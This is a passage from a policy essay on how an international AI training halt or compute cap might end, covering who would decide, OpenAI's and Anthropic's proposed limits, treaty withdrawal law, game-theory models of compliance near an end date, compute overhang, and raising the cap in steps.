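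In practice the decision would fall to the United States and China, either of which could block it. They would also appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person early. Depending on both governments for the job may make it hard for the head to tell either of them something unwelcome.

Scientists might not settle the matter either, because a consensus depends on who counts as an expert. Researchers at AI companies may gain from an early restart, and those whose institutes exist because of the halt may gain from a late one. The parties could reduce this problem by choosing the panel and its voting rule at the start, before anyone knows what the evidence will show.

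AI companies face the same difficulty with their own limits. OpenAI's proposed limits would rise as confidence in safety increases and as human abilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones.

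Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), the proposal acknowledges that applying the criteria would also take some judgement.

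Anthropic's delay raises the question of who decides even more directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough to start. Amodei's proposals could partly answer this complaint. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They could at least report whether the company had done the work it promised. The law he wants would also extend regulators' blocking power to a model's training and internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

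### When the treaty has no exit clause

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties agree. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and North Korea is still a party. An AI agreement without an exit clause would probably be treated the same way, unless its drafting history showed that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal.

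Article 62, the exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, applies only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform

The trigger that Finke considers most likely, an outside country becoming able to overtake the members, might not qualify. Anyone negotiating an AI agreement today would foresee such a country, since existing proposals already include provisions for one. The members would arguably also have the same obligation as before, to keep training below the cap, even though meeting it would have become more dangerous. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this exception to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

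A serious breach by one party can also give the others grounds to suspend or end a treaty. These rules would affect whether other countries saw a powerful country's departure as legitimate, and so how willing they would be to punish that country, but they would not physically stop it from leaving. If negotiators want members to be able to respond to an outsider, they should include an explicit right to do so in the treaty and not rely on Article 62.

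### What a known end date does to compliance

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why a known end date might encourage cheating. Suppose two states decide each year whether to keep to a limit. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. A state that cheats alone gets 5, and the other gets 0.

In any single year, cheating pays more whatever the other state does. But if the game continues, each state can threaten to cheat in every later year if the other cheats once. Let δ be the chance that there will be another year. Keeping to the limit is then worth R/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to it is at least as good if

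δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5. If a head start in AI is more valuable, so that T = 11, δ must be at least 0.8. A limit that works for modest AI systems could therefore fail for more powerful ones, even if the treaty and its inspections stay the same.

Suppose both states know that the limit will end after year five. Neither can later punish the other for cheating in year five, so both cheat that year. Both know this in year four, so complying that year gains them nothing, and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both cheat from year one.

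Real treaties don't usually collapse like this. The United States and Russia went on inspecting each other's missiles under START I until it expired. One reason is that states deal with each other on many other matters, and a state known for cheating can lose trade or allies. Another is that cheating just before a limit ends gains little. A company that starts a forbidden training run a month early gets a one-month head start, and inspectors might still catch it.

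The payoffs may also not fit AI. In an example from Carlsmith, a country that rushes ahead alone has a 50% chance of causing human extinction and a 50% chance of shaping the world on its own terms. If neither country rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10% and they share influence. If extinction is worth 0 and a world on one's own terms is worth 1, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Restraint is better if a shared world is worth more than about 0.56. A government that accepts this has no reason to cheat, even in the last year, as long as it expects its rival to hold back too.

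But a government that doubts the danger will weigh the choice differently. If it thinks rushing carries a 5% risk and restraint 1%, it will prefer restraint only if it values a shared world at least 96% as much as winning, so it would rush unless it hardly cared who won.

Expected renewal also changes the result. Suppose the limit runs in five-year terms, and at the end of each term there is a chance p of another. A state that cheats in the final year gains T − R immediately but loses 5(R − P) in each later term. On average there will be p/(1 − p) later terms, so it keeps to the limit if

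T − R ≤ 5(R − P) × p/(1 − p)

A 17% chance of renewal is enough to sustain cooperation with the original payoffs, and 44% is enough with T = 11. Both figures are lower than the 50% and 80% needed when the game might stop after any year, because each renewal adds five more years of cooperation.

This works only if every renewal can be followed by another. Under Finke's plan, the parties can extend once, for two years. If they expect never to agree on conditions, they know year seven will be the last, and cooperation in the model breaks down again. Expectations can also change quickly. An election that made renewal unlikely could tempt states to cheat well before the term ended.

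### A race at the end, or no end

Companies can legally prepare for restrictions to end, as navies did before their limits ended in 1936. An overhang, a build-up of capacity that companies can use as soon as restrictions end, is therefore probably a more serious risk than widespread cheating in the last year.

Developers could use about 1,000 times more compute after a five-year cap ended if the stock of chips doubled every six months during the cap, which is how fast the compute for the largest training runs has been growing. By a rough calculation, that increase alone would raise capabilities by about 1.2 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, or roughly twice the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The jump would be smaller if the agreement also limited chip production, as the hardwired pause would.

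A pause may still be useful even if it creates an overhang. Developers would have built comparable models earlier without it, so it gives safety researchers more time before those models arrive. But once the pause ends, several years of progress might happen in one year, with every company afraid that its rivals will move first. Safety researchers would then have much less time to keep up with each advance.

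The opposite danger is that a regime outlives its purpose because the people who run it benefit from it. Inspectors keep their jobs, and companies with approved models face fewer new competitors. A government that was ahead when the cap began may want to stay ahead. Finke recognises that somebody might spend heavily to keep the agreement in force even after safe development becomes possible.

Past controls offer mixed evidence on whether restrictions get lifted. The United States relaxed its encryption controls once their cost to business was clear. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and have kept their bans since. The bans may have lasted because they became entrenched, or because people still object to cloning.

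Which danger is greater probably depends on how long the halt lasts. In its first few years, AI companies would still have the money, chips and staff to lobby for an early end, so an overhang seems more likely. After fifteen years, many of those researchers would have moved to other work, while the inspection agency would have built up experienced staff and friends in government. Appointing people outside the agency to judge when the halt should end would reduce the danger of it lasting too long, especially if their careers didn't depend on the answer.

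### Raising the limit in steps

Finke envisages raising the compute cap in gradual steps. Three tenfold increases would permit the same thousandfold growth as a single expiry date. On Ho and colleagues' scale, each step would add about 0.4 points, a little less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers could train models at the new limit and inspectors could test them before the next increase. If something went wrong, the parties could stop raising the cap.

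Smaller steps should also make cheating less attractive, because a state that jumps ahead by one step gains less than one that jumps ahead by three. Carlsmith prefers this approach to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Developers would have to meet safety standards at every level, and regulators could adjust those standards. If secret projects were catching up, for example, the parties might accept somewhat weaker evidence of safety so that a supervised project could stay ahead. Scher and colleagues think leaders might face a similar choice between keeping a halt that some were evading and building superintelligence themselves.

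Lifting restrictions in steps has drawbacks too. Each step gives lobbyists another decision to influence and each government another chance to use its veto. A dangerous ability could also appear within a single step.

Algorithmic progress also loosens a fixed compute cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, doubling the cap every year would raise the effective limit sixfold a year. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether to control compute or capability. To hold capability steady, they would have to keep lowering the cap, and they could begin to relax the halt by leaving the cap unchanged.

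They also need a rule for what happens if they can't agree that developers have earned the next step. Under Finke's recommendation, failure to agree on conditions could remove the cap and release the whole overhang at once. Keeping the last agreed cap would be safer, but one government could then block progress indefinitely. A compromise would let the cap double each year during a deadlock unless inspectors had reported a specific danger. A single veto then couldn't make the halt permanent, and there would still be time to react because a thousandfold increase would take ten years.
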